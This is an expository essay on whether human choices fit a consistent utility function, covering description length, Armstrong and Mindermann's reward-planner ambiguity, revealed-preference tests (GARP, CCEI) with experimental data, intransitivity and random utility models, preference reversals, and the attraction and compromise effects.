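We can measure the length of a description in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Twenty drinks make 190 pairs, so listing a customer's choice from every pair takes 190 bits. If her choices follow a ranking, about 61 bits are enough, because there are about 2^61 ways to order twenty drinks. The ranking therefore describes her behaviour in about a third of the bits, while a function over menu-and-choice pairs still takes all 190.

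Tyler's opponents thought that a utility function for a whole person would be like the second case. In the discussion under *Deadlines and AI theory*, a forum post about the limits on real-time decisions, one critic described Dewey's 1-or-0 function as "True but generally meaningless". The critic objected that the function contains a copy of the agent, so a human utility function may be no simpler than a human brain. We could build a machine with the same utilities as a particular person, but it would simulate her, and no one has proved that anything simpler would work.

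Tyler answered that the brain might contain useless noise, which a utility function could leave out. He also thought it likely that the human utility function is "essentially" coded in the genome. The critic asked why he did not say it is coded in the laws of physics, since those also lead to human beings if we run them for long enough. DNA is more like a recipe than a blueprint, and it contains none of our culture. To get utilities from it, we would have to simulate the growth of an embryo and then the working of the brain. Tyler agreed that culture affects what people want, and said this was why he had written "essentially".

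If Tyler is right, the saving in information could be large. The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while an adult brain has about a hundred trillion connections. The objection about culture is also weaker than it sounds, because a person's culture reaches her largely through what she observes. A history-based function already takes those observations as input, so it doesn't need to contain her culture.

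But anything that shortens the utility function in this way also shortens an ordinary model of the person. If noise in the brain makes no difference to what she does, a model of her behaviour can leave it out too. If we can derive her utilities from her genome, we can also derive her behaviour from it. With Dewey's function, the two must be almost the same length, because a few extra lines turn a program that computes her actions into one that computes her utilities, or the reverse.

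A utility function shortens the description of an agent only when it is about something other than the agent's own behaviour. The rules of chess, the goal of winning and a method for searching through moves fit into a short program, whereas a table with a move for every position would be astronomically long. One of Tyler's critics doubted that humans are like the chess program, and expected that a person could be described in fewer bits as someone with interests and tolerances, who acts when something goes outside the range they will tolerate. To test this, we would have to build a working model of each kind and compare their lengths and predictions.

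A model with a short description may still take a long time to run. Growing a virtual brain from a genome would take far too long to be a practical way of predicting what someone will order for lunch, even if the program fitted on one page. A model's usefulness therefore depends on its speed as well as its length.

### Conflict on the inside

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) objects to Shah on different grounds. Even if a utility maximiser could behave in any way, some behaviour may be much more likely than the rest. And an outsider who finds a utility function that fits a creature's behaviour has not shown that the creature's own preferences are consistent.

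Grace asks us to imagine two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are happy sitting together. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, so the same utility function fits both. But we expect the second couple to settle their disagreement eventually and drive off, while the first will probably stay. Similarly, a person with conflicting preferences has a reason to resolve the conflict, and may behave differently once they do. Grace thinks such changes will tend to make behaviour look more goal-directed, because people waste less effort when they stop working against themselves.

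Grace says we don't know how strong this pressure is, but that it cannot be overwhelming, because humans still violate expected utility in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years. The argument may not apply at all to a creature that has nothing like preferences. Grace also agrees with Shah that a consistent agent without goals is logically possible.

Her reply is most useful to someone who accepts the mentalist reading. On that reading, a utility function can be right or wrong about a couple's preferences, which are real even if no one can observe them. An as-if theorist who looks only at whether each car moves cannot distinguish the two couples until one of them drives away.

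### Goals and planning

If preferences are inside a person, an observer trying to work them out from her behaviour has to infer two things at once: what she wants, and how she gets from that to what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call these the reward function and the planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation. The planner turns those scores into a policy, which specifies what the person will do in every situation. Her rationality, biases and mistakes are all part of the planner.

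Take a customer who orders tea if it is available, otherwise coffee, otherwise milk. Here are two explanations of her behaviour.

| | Tea | Coffee | Milk | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes tea and chooses well | 2 | 1 | 0 | takes the highest score |
| She hates tea and chooses badly | −2 | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest score |

Both explanations imply that she will order tea from the full menu, coffee when the tea runs out, and tea when the coffee runs out. No menu of these drinks would let us tell the explanations apart by her order, even though she always gets the available drink she likes best under one and the one she likes least under the other.

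The same trick works for planners that are neither perfect nor perfectly perverse. For any planner p, we can define a reversed planner that responds to a reward function R as p would respond to −R. If we give the reversed planner −R, the two minus signs cancel and it produces the same policy as p with R. Suppose the customer likes tea but, when she is tired, orders whatever is at the top of the board. A customer with the reversed planner and a dislike of tea would make the same orders, including on the mornings when she is tired.

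An even simpler alternative is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces her actual policy. It is compatible with every reward function, so we could say that she wants tea, world peace or nothing.

More observation does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows a person's entire policy. The problem is worse than the arbitrary zero and unit of a utility scale, which make no difference to what she prefers. It also matters to anyone who wants to act on her behalf, because if every reward function remains possible, then whatever a helper does is at least half as bad as the worst he could do according to some reward function.

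Simplicity gives us little reason to prefer the sensible explanation to the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The perverse explanation needs only two extra minus signs, so it is hardly longer than the sensible one. Any explanation that fits her behaviour contains enough information to compute her policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. The planner that ignores rewards and repeats the policy, together with a reward of zero for everything, is therefore about as short as an explanation can be. Dewey's 1-or-0 function, paired with a planner that takes the highest score, is about equally short.

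These results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation took a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the empty ones. They point out that human biases are full of detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation that separates what people want from such influences has to specify how large each influence is. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they do over Allais's gambles. This makes the conjecture plausible, but the problem of the minus signs would remain even if it were false.

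Yet every day we work out what other people want, and we often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and how sensibly they pursue it, and that we did not get these assumptions from observing behaviour. For example, economists who infer a shopper's preferences from her purchases assume that she chooses what she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is often an acceptable approximation, but someone who fails to get something within her reach did not necessarily want to fail.

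## Do people choose consistently when the options are given?

An economist who assumes that a shopper buys what she prefers can at least check whether a single ranking could explain all her purchases. The economist can use prices to work out what else she could have bought for the same money.

### Two orders that contradict each other

Suppose a customer has $10 a day to spend on tea and cake for her office. On Monday tea costs $1 and cake costs $2, and she buys 2 teas and 4 cakes. On Tuesday tea costs $2 and cake costs $1, and she buys 4 teas and 2 cakes.

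| | Cost of Monday's order (2 teas, 4 cakes) | Cost of Tuesday's order (4 teas, 2 cakes) |
|---|---|---|
| At Monday's prices | $10 | $8 |
| At Tuesday's prices | $8 | $10 |

On Monday she could have had Tuesday's order and spent the remaining $2 on more tea. If she always prefers more to less, Monday's order must be strictly better for her than Tuesday's. But on Tuesday she could have had Monday's order with $2 to spare, so Tuesday's order must also be strictly better than Monday's. No utility function that increases with the amounts of tea and cake fits both days. (The condition that more is better rules out indifference between all orders.)

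The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. On each occasion i, a person buys bundle x_i at prices p_i, when bundle x_j would have cost her p_i·x_j. Bundle x_i is directly revealed preferred to x_j if she could have afforded x_j when she bought x_i, that is, if p_i·x_j ≤ p_i·x_i. It is revealed preferred to x_j if a chain of these comparisons leads from x_i to x_j. GARP requires that if x_i is revealed preferred to x_j, then x_i did not cost less than x_j when she bought x_j.

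In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that GARP is exactly the right test. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, state his theorem as the equivalence of three conditions:

1. Some continuous, concave and increasing utility function reaches its maximum, within each budget, at the bundle the person bought.
2. There are numbers U_i and positive numbers λ_i such that U_i ≤ U_j + λ_j p_j·(x_i − x_j) for every pair of occasions i and j.
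3. The purchases satisfy GARP.

We can think of U_i as her utility on occasion i and λ_i as the utility an extra dollar would have given her then. For the two orders above, the inequalities are U_Mon ≤ U_Tue − 2λ_Tue and U_Tue ≤ U_Mon − 2λ_Mon. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_Tue + λ_Mon), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

Now suppose she had bought 4 teas and 3 cakes on Monday, and 3 teas and 4 cakes on Tuesday. Each order would have cost $11 on the other day, so neither is revealed preferred to the other and GARP holds. The inequalities are satisfied if both Us are 0 and both λs are 1. One utility function that fits is the smaller of (teas + 2 × cakes) and (2 × teas + cakes). No order she could buy for $10 on Monday has a utility above 10, and hers has a utility of exactly 10. The same is true on Tuesday.

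People either pass or fail GARP, but Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index (CCEI) measures how close they come to passing. To calculate it, we shrink every budget by the same proportion, just enough to remove the contradictions. The CCEI is the fraction of each budget that remains. If we shrink the customer's daily budget from $10 to $9, she could still have bought the other order for $8 and had money left over, so the contradiction remains. At $8 she could only just have afforded it, so neither order has to be strictly better and GARP holds. Her CCEI is therefore 0.8, and economists would say that her inconsistency wasted up to 20% of her money. The worst contradiction determines the score, so one careless purchase can give a low CCEI to someone whose other choices are all consistent.

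### Fifty budgets each

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, applied these tests to 154 people who had taken part in an earlier experiment in California. In each of 50 rounds, each person divided a budget among three accounts. Only one account would pay out, at one token of experimental money for each token in it. Participants knew that one account had a one-in-three chance of paying out and that the other two had a combined chance of two in three, but not how that chance was split between them. A computer drew new prices at random in each round, and at the end it picked one round and paid the person for it.

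Only 20 of the 154 participants satisfied GARP perfectly, but most of the others came close. Half of all participants had a CCEI of at least 0.964, so their contradictions cost them at most 3.6% of their budget. Dembo and colleagues had also run the same experiment on 168 people who knew that each account had a one-in-three chance. Their scores were very similar, with a median of 0.968.

The contradictions were mostly between two bundles. Everyone who violated GARP made choices that ranked at least one pair of bundles both ways, like the customer's two orders. Only 25 people also had longer circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, that contained no such pair. For all but four people, removing the direct contradictions also removed the longer circles.

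Expected utility has stricter requirements, and nobody met them perfectly. One is never to choose a gamble when another gives a better chance of every prize. If the customer's teas and cakes were tokens in two accounts that were equally likely to pay, Monday's order would be a mistake whatever she ordered on Tuesday, because swapping the two amounts would have given her the same chances of the same prizes for $8.

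Dembo and colleagues calculated a version of the CCEI for each requirement, which shows where people's choices fall furthest short. When participants knew the odds, most of the shortfall came from failing to have a consistent ranking that respects better chances. The remaining requirements of expected utility added a further shortfall only about a fifth as large. In these experiments, people mostly fell short of conditions more basic than independence, which Allais's gambles are designed to test.

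When people did not know the odds, by contrast, more than three-quarters scored above 0.9 for having some utility function, but only 29% did so for expected utility. One participant put nearly equal amounts into the two accounts with unknown chances in almost every round, so that it would hardly matter which one paid. This person scored 0.943 for having a utility function but only 0.660 for expected utility. Many people dislike relying on unknown odds, and this preference can be perfectly consistent, but expected utility does not allow for it.

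Other participants seem to have followed very simple rules. One bought nearly the same number of tokens in all three accounts in every round, and another usually put everything into the cheapest account. Both scored above 0.99 for consistency with a utility function. An extremely cautious person would choose equal amounts, while someone who cares only about the average payment would buy the cheapest tokens. But a participant could also use either rule to get through 50 rounds without comparing utilities, like the café customer with a memorised list of drinks.

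### A whole population

People who volunteer for laboratory experiments may be unusually good at such tasks. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, therefore ran a similar experiment online with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. The experiment used 25 budgets and only two accounts, each equally likely to pay. Silverman (2015), one of the four researchers, presented the distribution of scores in a conference talk.

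| Percentile of CCEI | Unknown odds, California (154 people) | Known odds (168 people) | Dutch adults (1,182 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75th | 0.991 | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| 50th | 0.964 | 0.968 | 0.930 |
| 25th | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.808 |
| 10th | 0.864 | 0.828 | 0.676 |

The most consistent Dutch adults did as well as anyone tested in the laboratory, but the least consistent did much worse. A tenth of the adults could have wasted almost a third of their budget or more. People who were younger, more educated or better paid tended to be more consistent.

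Choi and colleagues also found that when the person in charge of a household's finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency in the experiment, the household had 15–19% more wealth, even after adjusting for income, education and occupation. This suggests that the score measures something that matters in real decisions. But it does not show that consistency makes people rich, since people with more money to manage may get more practice with this kind of problem.

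In the working paper that preceded the article, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) list several reasons someone might violate GARP. She may miscalculate, click on the wrong point, or find the problem too hard and use a shortcut that leads to contradictions. Her choices may also depend on something the researchers did not record, such as what she had come to expect by that round. Her utility function then has an extra input, and if that input changes from round to round, she can violate GARP while choosing exactly what she wants each time.

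Unrecorded influences are a bigger problem outside the laboratory. In *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, Crawford and Pless (2026) studied 1,664 Danish households that scanned the barcodes of their purchases throughout 2015. The average household shopped on about 129 days and bought 488 different products. Crawford and Pless estimate that inconsistent choices cost households almost half of their day-to-day budget on average, far more than in the experiments.

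I would not read this as proof that the Danes could live equally well on half the groceries.

A household that stocks up on coffee on Monday doesn't need any on Tuesday, whatever the price, and several people with different tastes may share one basket. The record also includes a price only when the household buys the product, so 98% of the prices are missing for the average household. Crawford and Pless reply that people who reported stress or anxiety chose more consistently than others in similar circumstances, whereas contradictions that came only from the fineness of the data would be unrelated to how people feel. This is good evidence that the differences between households aren't just an artefact of the data, but it doesn't establish that the average loss is as large as half.

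### How easy is it to pass?

Budgets allow infinitely many possible purchases, so economists can't count patterns as we did for pairs of drinks. Instead, they measure the share of possible purchases that satisfies GARP, which is the chance that someone would satisfy it if she divided her money at random.

Suppose the customer with $10 divides her money at random each day, with every division equally likely. Monday's order costs less than $10 at Tuesday's prices only if she spends less than a third of her money on tea on Monday. Tuesday's order costs less than $10 at Monday's prices only if she spends less than a third on cake on Tuesday. She fails the test only if she does both, which has a chance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so she would pass eight times in nine.

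Crawford and Tian show that the test becomes easier to pass with more goods, even though there is more to keep track of. In their illustration with two goods and two budgets, about 0.82 of possible behaviour passes, and in the version with three goods about 0.95 does. For a fixed number of budgets, the share that passes tends to 1 as the number of goods grows, and the share that fails shrinks exponentially.

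This is because a contradiction requires each basket to be affordable on the other occasion. Suppose a shop sells a hundred goods, and between Monday and Tuesday half of them double in price and the other half halve. A basket with equal spending on each good would cost 25% more on Tuesday, because the average of 2 and ½ is 1.25. A random basket of many goods nearly always spreads spending almost evenly, so it too would be unaffordable on the other day. The shopper then reveals no preference between the two baskets and cannot contradict herself.

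This holds only if relative prices keep varying as the number of goods grows. If the café added coffee, juice and milk but charged the same for each of them on both days, a random shopper would still pass exactly eight times in nine.

Crawford and Tian also ran simulations with prices that varied as much as those in a record of grocery shopping in Denver. With ten budgets, more than 95% of random behaviour passed the consistency test once there were 11 goods; with fifty budgets, this took 20 goods. Extra assumptions can make the test harder again. With 24 goods and ten budgets, almost all random behaviour passes, but at most 7% passes if the shopper must also have consistent preferences within each of six groups of four goods.

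Dembo and colleagues say that using three accounts instead of two makes their test stronger, whereas Crawford and Tian warn that extra goods may weaken such experiments. The mathematics does not settle this, because it covers the case of many goods and does not guarantee that a third good makes GARP easier to satisfy. Still, 134 of the 154 participants failed, so the test was clearly hard enough to detect violations. The warning matters more for supermarket studies. Danish households did badly on a test that random shoppers should pass, but those random shoppers spread their money over everything in the shop, while a Danish household bought about eight products per trip.

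People choose more consistently from a short list than they do in the budget experiments. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) reanalysed two experiments without risk, one with four options and 11 menus and the other with five options and 16 menus. In both, a single ranking perfectly fitted the choices of most participants. This would rarely happen by chance. In the four-option experiment, the 11 menus were all the possible sets of two or more options, and there are 20,736 ways to choose one option from each. Only 24 of them fit a strict ranking, so someone who chose at random would fit one about once in 864 attempts. One likely reason people are less consistent in the budget experiments is that a budget contains a huge number of nearly identical options, and a slightly misplaced click can be enough to violate GARP.

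### Do preferences run in circles?

Psychologists have looked for intransitive preferences more directly. Such preferences might arise if someone picks the gamble with the larger prize unless the chances of winning differ by more than five percentage points, in which case she picks the gamble with the better chance.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | $5.00 |
| B | 34% | $4.75 |
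| C | 38% | $4.50 |

She chooses A over B and B over C because the prize is larger, but C over A because the chance of winning is better. As in Temkin's example of the three cars, the consideration that matters most depends on which two options are being compared.

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people have intransitive preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. His main experiment used five gambles, which make ten pairs, and he showed each pair to every participant 20 times with other questions in between. People did not always choose the same gamble from a pair, so Tversky counted them as preferring the one they chose more than half the time. By this standard, he concluded that some participants had intransitive preferences.

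Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that the standard is wrong. In their example, a student, Jim, meets his adviser three times a week and offers her two places to choose from each time. She goes to whichever is nearer, and she teaches beside the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. Overall, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. Tversky would have called this a circle, although her ranking by distance is transitive on each day.

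So instead of assuming one fixed ranking plus errors, Regenwetter and colleagues let a person have different rankings at different times, each of them transitive. This still restricts what she can do. If P(A,B) is how often she chooses A over B, transitivity implies that

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

Jim's adviser just satisfies this triangle inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum allowed. Another student's adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. No mixture of transitive rankings could produce her choices, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though she looks more sensible than Jim's adviser and is transitive by Tversky's standard.

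Regenwetter and colleagues checked Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies of humans and animals for violations of the triangle inequality. They found violations only about as often as chance would produce them in a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor review six replications of Tversky's gambling experiment and report that early replications supported him, but more recent work has cast doubt on the evidence.

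Counting circles can also exaggerate how inconsistent someone is. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a person who ranks 102 options perfectly, except that she prefers the very worst to the very best. That one reversal creates 100 circles, because each of the other options completes one. This helps to explain a result from the budget experiment with unknown odds. A tenth of the participants had more than 100,000 violations of GARP, yet a person at that point in the distribution wasted no more than about 14% of her budget.

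These results weaken the case for intransitive preferences, but they don't prove that preferences are transitive. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would satisfy the triangle inequality, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is below 1. So would someone whose preferences formed a cycle half the time and the reverse cycle the other half. The reanalysis also keeps transitivity by dropping the assumption that a person uses the same ranking on every occasion. We can assign Jim's adviser a stable utility function only if we know where she is teaching and include the distance in each option's description.

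### Utility functions drawn at random

The model behind the triangle inequality is what economists call a random utility model. In these models, the chooser takes the option with the highest utility, according to a utility function drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The distribution can describe one person whose tastes vary from day to day, or a population whose members have different tastes.

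Kitamura and Stoye (2018), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, show how to test the population version while assuming nothing about people's tastes except that they prefer more to less. Suppose 60% of the café's customers on Monday place an order that would have cost them less on Tuesday, and 50% on Tuesday place one that would have cost them less on Monday. These shares add up to 110%, so if the same people came on both days, at least 10% of them must have contradicted themselves. With two budgets like these, the model holds only if the two shares add up to no more than 100%.

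Kitamura and Stoye applied the general version to British household spending on five types of goods. The estimated spending patterns did not fit the model exactly, but the mismatch was small enough to be due to sampling error. However, a population can pass this test even if many people in it are inconsistent. If both shares at the café were 50%, the customers would pass, although half of them might have contradicted themselves. The British spending could therefore have come from a population of consistent maximisers, but the result does not show that each household was consistent.

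We can't tell from the frequencies of someone's choices alone whether her tastes change or she makes mistakes. The Boltzmann rule, which assumes fixed utilities and occasional errors, gives exactly the same choice probabilities as a random utility model that adds a random amount, drawn from a suitable distribution, to each utility and assumes the person always picks the option with the highest total.

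### Unstable preferences or noisy choices?

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic measured the same preferences in two ways, by asking people to choose between bets and to price each one. One bet was safer, with a high chance of a moderate prize, and the other was riskier, with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but then put a higher price on the riskier one. Researchers have since found this "preference reversal" many times, and some conclude that people have no stable preferences and instead form them for each task.

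O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, argue that this conclusion is too quick. If someone has a stable preference for the safer bet but responds with some noise, she should favour it more than half the time in both tasks. But nothing requires the noise to be the same in both. Here is an invented population of 100 people who meet this condition:

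| | People | Choose the safer bet | Value the safer bet more highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the safer bet | 60 | 90% | 55% |
| Prefer the riskier bet | 40 | 40% | 10% |
| Everyone | 100 | 70% | 37% |

The totals appear to show a large reversal, although nobody's preference has changed. To reject the hypothesis that preferences are stable, a researcher has to show that the two percentages differ by more than noise and differences between people could explain.

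O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this test to 323 earlier experiments, and to 424 experiments in which the same people made both choices and valuations. Across both sets, people appeared more cautious when choosing than when valuing in 70–80% of experiments, as expected from the earlier literature. But even under the strictest assumptions about noise, the results were statistically incompatible with stable preferences in only 20% of the 323 experiments and 12% of the 424.

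A more powerful test uses the link between each person's choice and her own valuation. If she values the safer bet much more highly, she should be very likely to choose it, and the size of the noise determines how likely. O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that both preferences and noise follow normal distributions, and divided the experiments with linked data into 84 groups. They rejected stable preferences in about 80% of the groups. People were more cautious in choices than in valuations in about half of the groups, and less cautious in the rest. So instability seems to be common, but the usual explanation that choosing makes people more cautious is too simple. The rejections could also mean that normal distributions describe the noise poorly.

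Noise can look like a violation of expected utility. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides both chances by four, so expected utility requires the same preference in both pairs. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, and some test for it by comparing how people value the bets. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) gives a model in which comparing valuations biases the test of whether the effect exists, even though a person's departures from expected utility are random and equally likely in either direction.

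Some departures from expected utility are systematic, not random. Dembo and colleagues simulated people who treated the three accounts as equally likely to pay but made random errors, and matched them to real participants with equally good scores on that assumption. When they then allowed for caution or boldness about the unknown odds, the real participants' scores improved more than those of the simulated people, so the real departures had a pattern that random errors lacked.

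## Does an option keep its value when the other options change?

Random errors and changing tastes can explain much of people's inconsistency, and neither depends on which other options are available. A customer who likes tea slightly better than coffee may sometimes order coffee by mistake, but she should like tea just as much when the café also sells juice. If adding juice changes how she compares tea with coffee, her choices show menu dependence, and no single scale of value for drinks describes her choices from both menus.

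### What fixed values imply

Suppose a maximiser who is never indifferent picks tea from a menu of tea, coffee and milk. Tea then has the highest utility of the three, so she must also pick it when the milk runs out. For the same reason, adding milk to a menu of tea and coffee can make her switch to milk, but not from tea to coffee.

For people who choose with some randomness, we need a version of this in probabilities. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the odds between two options to be the same on every menu. (This is a different condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which is about mixing lotteries.) Fixed utilities imply it under the Boltzmann rule, because the odds of tea against coffee are then

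P(tea) / P(coffee) = e^u(tea) / e^u(coffee),

and no other drink appears in the formula. If a customer orders tea 70% of the time and coffee 30%, and the café adds a juice that she likes as much as coffee, the three drinks will share her orders in the ratio 7 : 3 : 3. That is about 54%, 23% and 23%, and the odds of tea against coffee are still 7 to 3.

Real groups of customers can easily violate Luce's condition, even when every customer follows a fixed ranking perfectly. Suppose half of a café's customers prefer any tea to coffee and the other half prefer coffee. The café adds a second brand of tea that is almost identical to the first, and the tea drinkers split evenly between the two. Coffee keeps its 50%, but the first tea falls from 50% to 25%, so its odds against coffee fall from 1:1 to 1:2. This is the similarity effect, which Amos Tversky demonstrated in 1972. A new option takes most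 of its share from the options it resembles.

A weaker condition, regularity, requires only that adding an option never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. Random utility models, in which the ranking varies between people or occasions, satisfy it. In these models, anyone who picks coffee from a large menu ranks it above everything else on that menu, so they would still pick it if other options were removed. Coffee's share of choices is therefore at least as high on the smaller menu. This holds as long as the mix of rankings is the same for both menus.

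A violation of regularity is therefore much more serious than a similarity effect, because even a population of maximisers with different tastes could not produce it. As late as 1977, Luce wrote that no experiment had refuted regularity.

### A beer that nobody should buy

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, set out to refute it. They asked 153 business students to choose between products described by two numbers each. One of their problems offered three beers:

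| Brand | Price of a six-pack | Average quality rating (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| I | $1.80 | 50 |
| II | $2.60 | 70 |
| III | $3.00 | 70 |

Brand III is a bad buy because brand II is just as good and costs 40 cents less. Economists say that II dominates III. Brand I does not, because its quality is lower than III's. Brand III is the decoy, brand II the target and brand I the competitor.

Adding a decoy usually made its target more popular. For example, 44% of the students chose a particular car over one other, but 66% of a comparable group chose it when a decoy was also available. The target's share rose in 18 of 24 such comparisons, and the average change across all 24 was a gain of about 9 percentage points. Hardly anyone chose the decoys. This increase in the target's share is called the attraction effect, and it violates regularity.

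Comparing groups cannot show directly that any one student changed her mind, so Huber and colleagues had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later, without the decoys. The effect was smaller. The targets' share was 56% with decoys and 53% without. Students switched between target and competitor in 109 cases, and in 69 of these they had chosen the target when the decoy was present. Some students may have remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which would hide part of the effect.

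One possible explanation is that the decoy stretches the range of an attribute. Brand II costs 80 cents more than brand I, which may seem a smaller difference when prices go up to $3.00. But decoys that stretched the range further worked no better, so this can't be the full explanation. Another explanation is that people compare options in pairs. Choosing between I and II is hard, but choosing between II and III is easy, so someone who wants an easy decision, or who counts how many comparisons each beer wins, will tend to choose II.

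People already knew of cases in which regularity should fail. A woman in a small town may not want a hat if the shop has a second one just like it, because a neighbour could buy the other. A diner may refuse to order the most expensive dish, so adding an even more expensive one makes him more likely to order the dish he would have refused. Like Sen's dinner guest, these people care about something that depends on the menu, and we can restore a utility function by including it in the description of the option. This is harder to do with the beers. Whether a beer is "cheaper than an equally good beer on the list" depends on the menu, but it would be odd to want a beer for that reason. A student might have taken the list as evidence of what other people buy, in which case she learned something from the decoy. Otherwise, brand II would be the same option on both menus under Broome's rule.

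The compromise effect is closely related to the attraction effect but doesn't need a dominated option. People choose an option more often because a new extreme option puts it in the middle. Huber and colleagues imagined a shop that stocks camel-hair jackets at $100 and $150 and can't sell the $150 one. The shop adds a $250 jacket, which doesn't sell either, but sales of the $150 jacket go up. Itamar Simonson later documented a general tendency of this kind.

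### Jelly beans, hotel rooms and televisions

People rarely choose beer from a table of quality ratings. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports 19 studies in which people could see, taste or otherwise perceive at least one attribute without numbers. In some, people chose between hotel rooms with photographs of the décor, or between an apple and an orange with or without a mouldy orange beside them. None of the studies found an attraction effect. The target's share rose in three of them, stayed the same in two and fell in 14.

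Some of those falls are unremarkable because a few people chose the decoy. Others look like the opposite of attraction. After tasting normal cherry and grape Kool-Aid, 53% of people chose grape, but only 39% did if they had also tasted a watered-down grape. The share of people choosing one spring water fell from 70% to 52% when the menu included another with the brand name Duck Fart. Only the result for water was clearly more than chance. Perhaps a bad example of something puts people off the good ones.

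These studies differed from the classic ones in many ways besides lacking numbers, so Frederick and colleagues also presented the same options in two formats. They showed the chance of winning a gamble as either a percentage or the shaded part of a wheel, and the picture quality of a television as either a rating or a photograph.

| Options | Format | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
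|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first experiment | Percentages | 14% | 28% |
| | Wheels | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, second experiment | Percentages | 21% | 37% |
| | Wheels | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Ratings | 33% | 57% |
| | Photographs | 53% | 35% |

The decoy helped the target in every experiment that used numbers and in none that used pictures. Frederick and colleagues repeated the television experiment with 4,033 people browsing the web and did not find the drop with photographs again, so it was probably due to chance.

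The result of the web experiment also depends on how careless answers are treated. With numerical ratings, the target's share was 29% without the decoy and 28% with it, so regularity held. The decoy took 16%, and the competitor fell from 71% to 56%. Frederick and colleagues assumed that people who chose the decoy were clicking at random, and that equally many had clicked at random on each of the other televisions. After they removed these answers, the target's share was 10% without the decoy and 23% with it. The raw figures violate only the independence condition, and the violation of regularity depends on the assumption about random clicking.

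*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reported 91 attempts to produce the effect with 23 kinds of product. Only 11 succeeded reliably, and the effect was smaller when pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions distinguished the options.

### The defenders' reply

Huber and his co-authors replied that many of these failures were to be expected. According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025), they argued that a decoy may not work if people already have a strong preference between target and competitor, can't easily see that the target dominates the decoy, disagree about how much each attribute matters, or have strong feelings about the decoy. People plausibly do have strong feelings about Duck Fart water. But in 2021 Trendl and colleagues ran an experiment with films that was designed to avoid all of these problems,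 and they found an effect of almost exactly zero.

The attraction effect does not seem to be limited to numerals, since researchers have reported it in honeybees, cats and slime moulds. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) notes that it is also large when people see numbers as graphics, although it has very rarely appeared with physical objects or images of them. The large effect with graphics is hard to reconcile with the results for probability wheels, which are graphics too. *Re-evaluating the Numerical-Perceptual Distinction in the Attraction Effect* calls the distinction between numerical and perceptual options superficial.

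*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* offers a more specific explanation, in which people compare options in pairs and choose the one with the most wins. The target beats the decoy, which puts it one win ahead if the competitor doesn't clearly beat the decoy too. If the competitor beats the decoy just as easily, both get a win and the decoy makes no difference.

Many earlier experiments on perception asked people to pick the largest of several rectangles. Suppose the target is 10 units wide and 5 high, the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, and the decoy is 10 wide and 4 high. The target dominates the decoy because it is just as wide and taller. The competitor doesn't, because it is narrower than the decoy. But someone who judges by area compares 50, 50 and 40, so the decoy is clearly worse than both. The study therefore used star-like shapes that people could easily tell were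 smaller than the target but found harder to compare with the competitor. The attraction effect appeared with these shapes, but rectangles in the same triangular layout produced no overall effect in either direction.

If this explanation is right, people have a single scale when they can easily combine the attributes. Those who can combine width and height into area also see that the competitor beats the decoy, and the attraction effect disappears. The effect persists when the attributes are hard to combine, as when weighing 20 points of beer quality against 80 cents. The explanation does not yet account for the film results, because nobody has shown that people in that case found both comparisons with the decoy equally easy.

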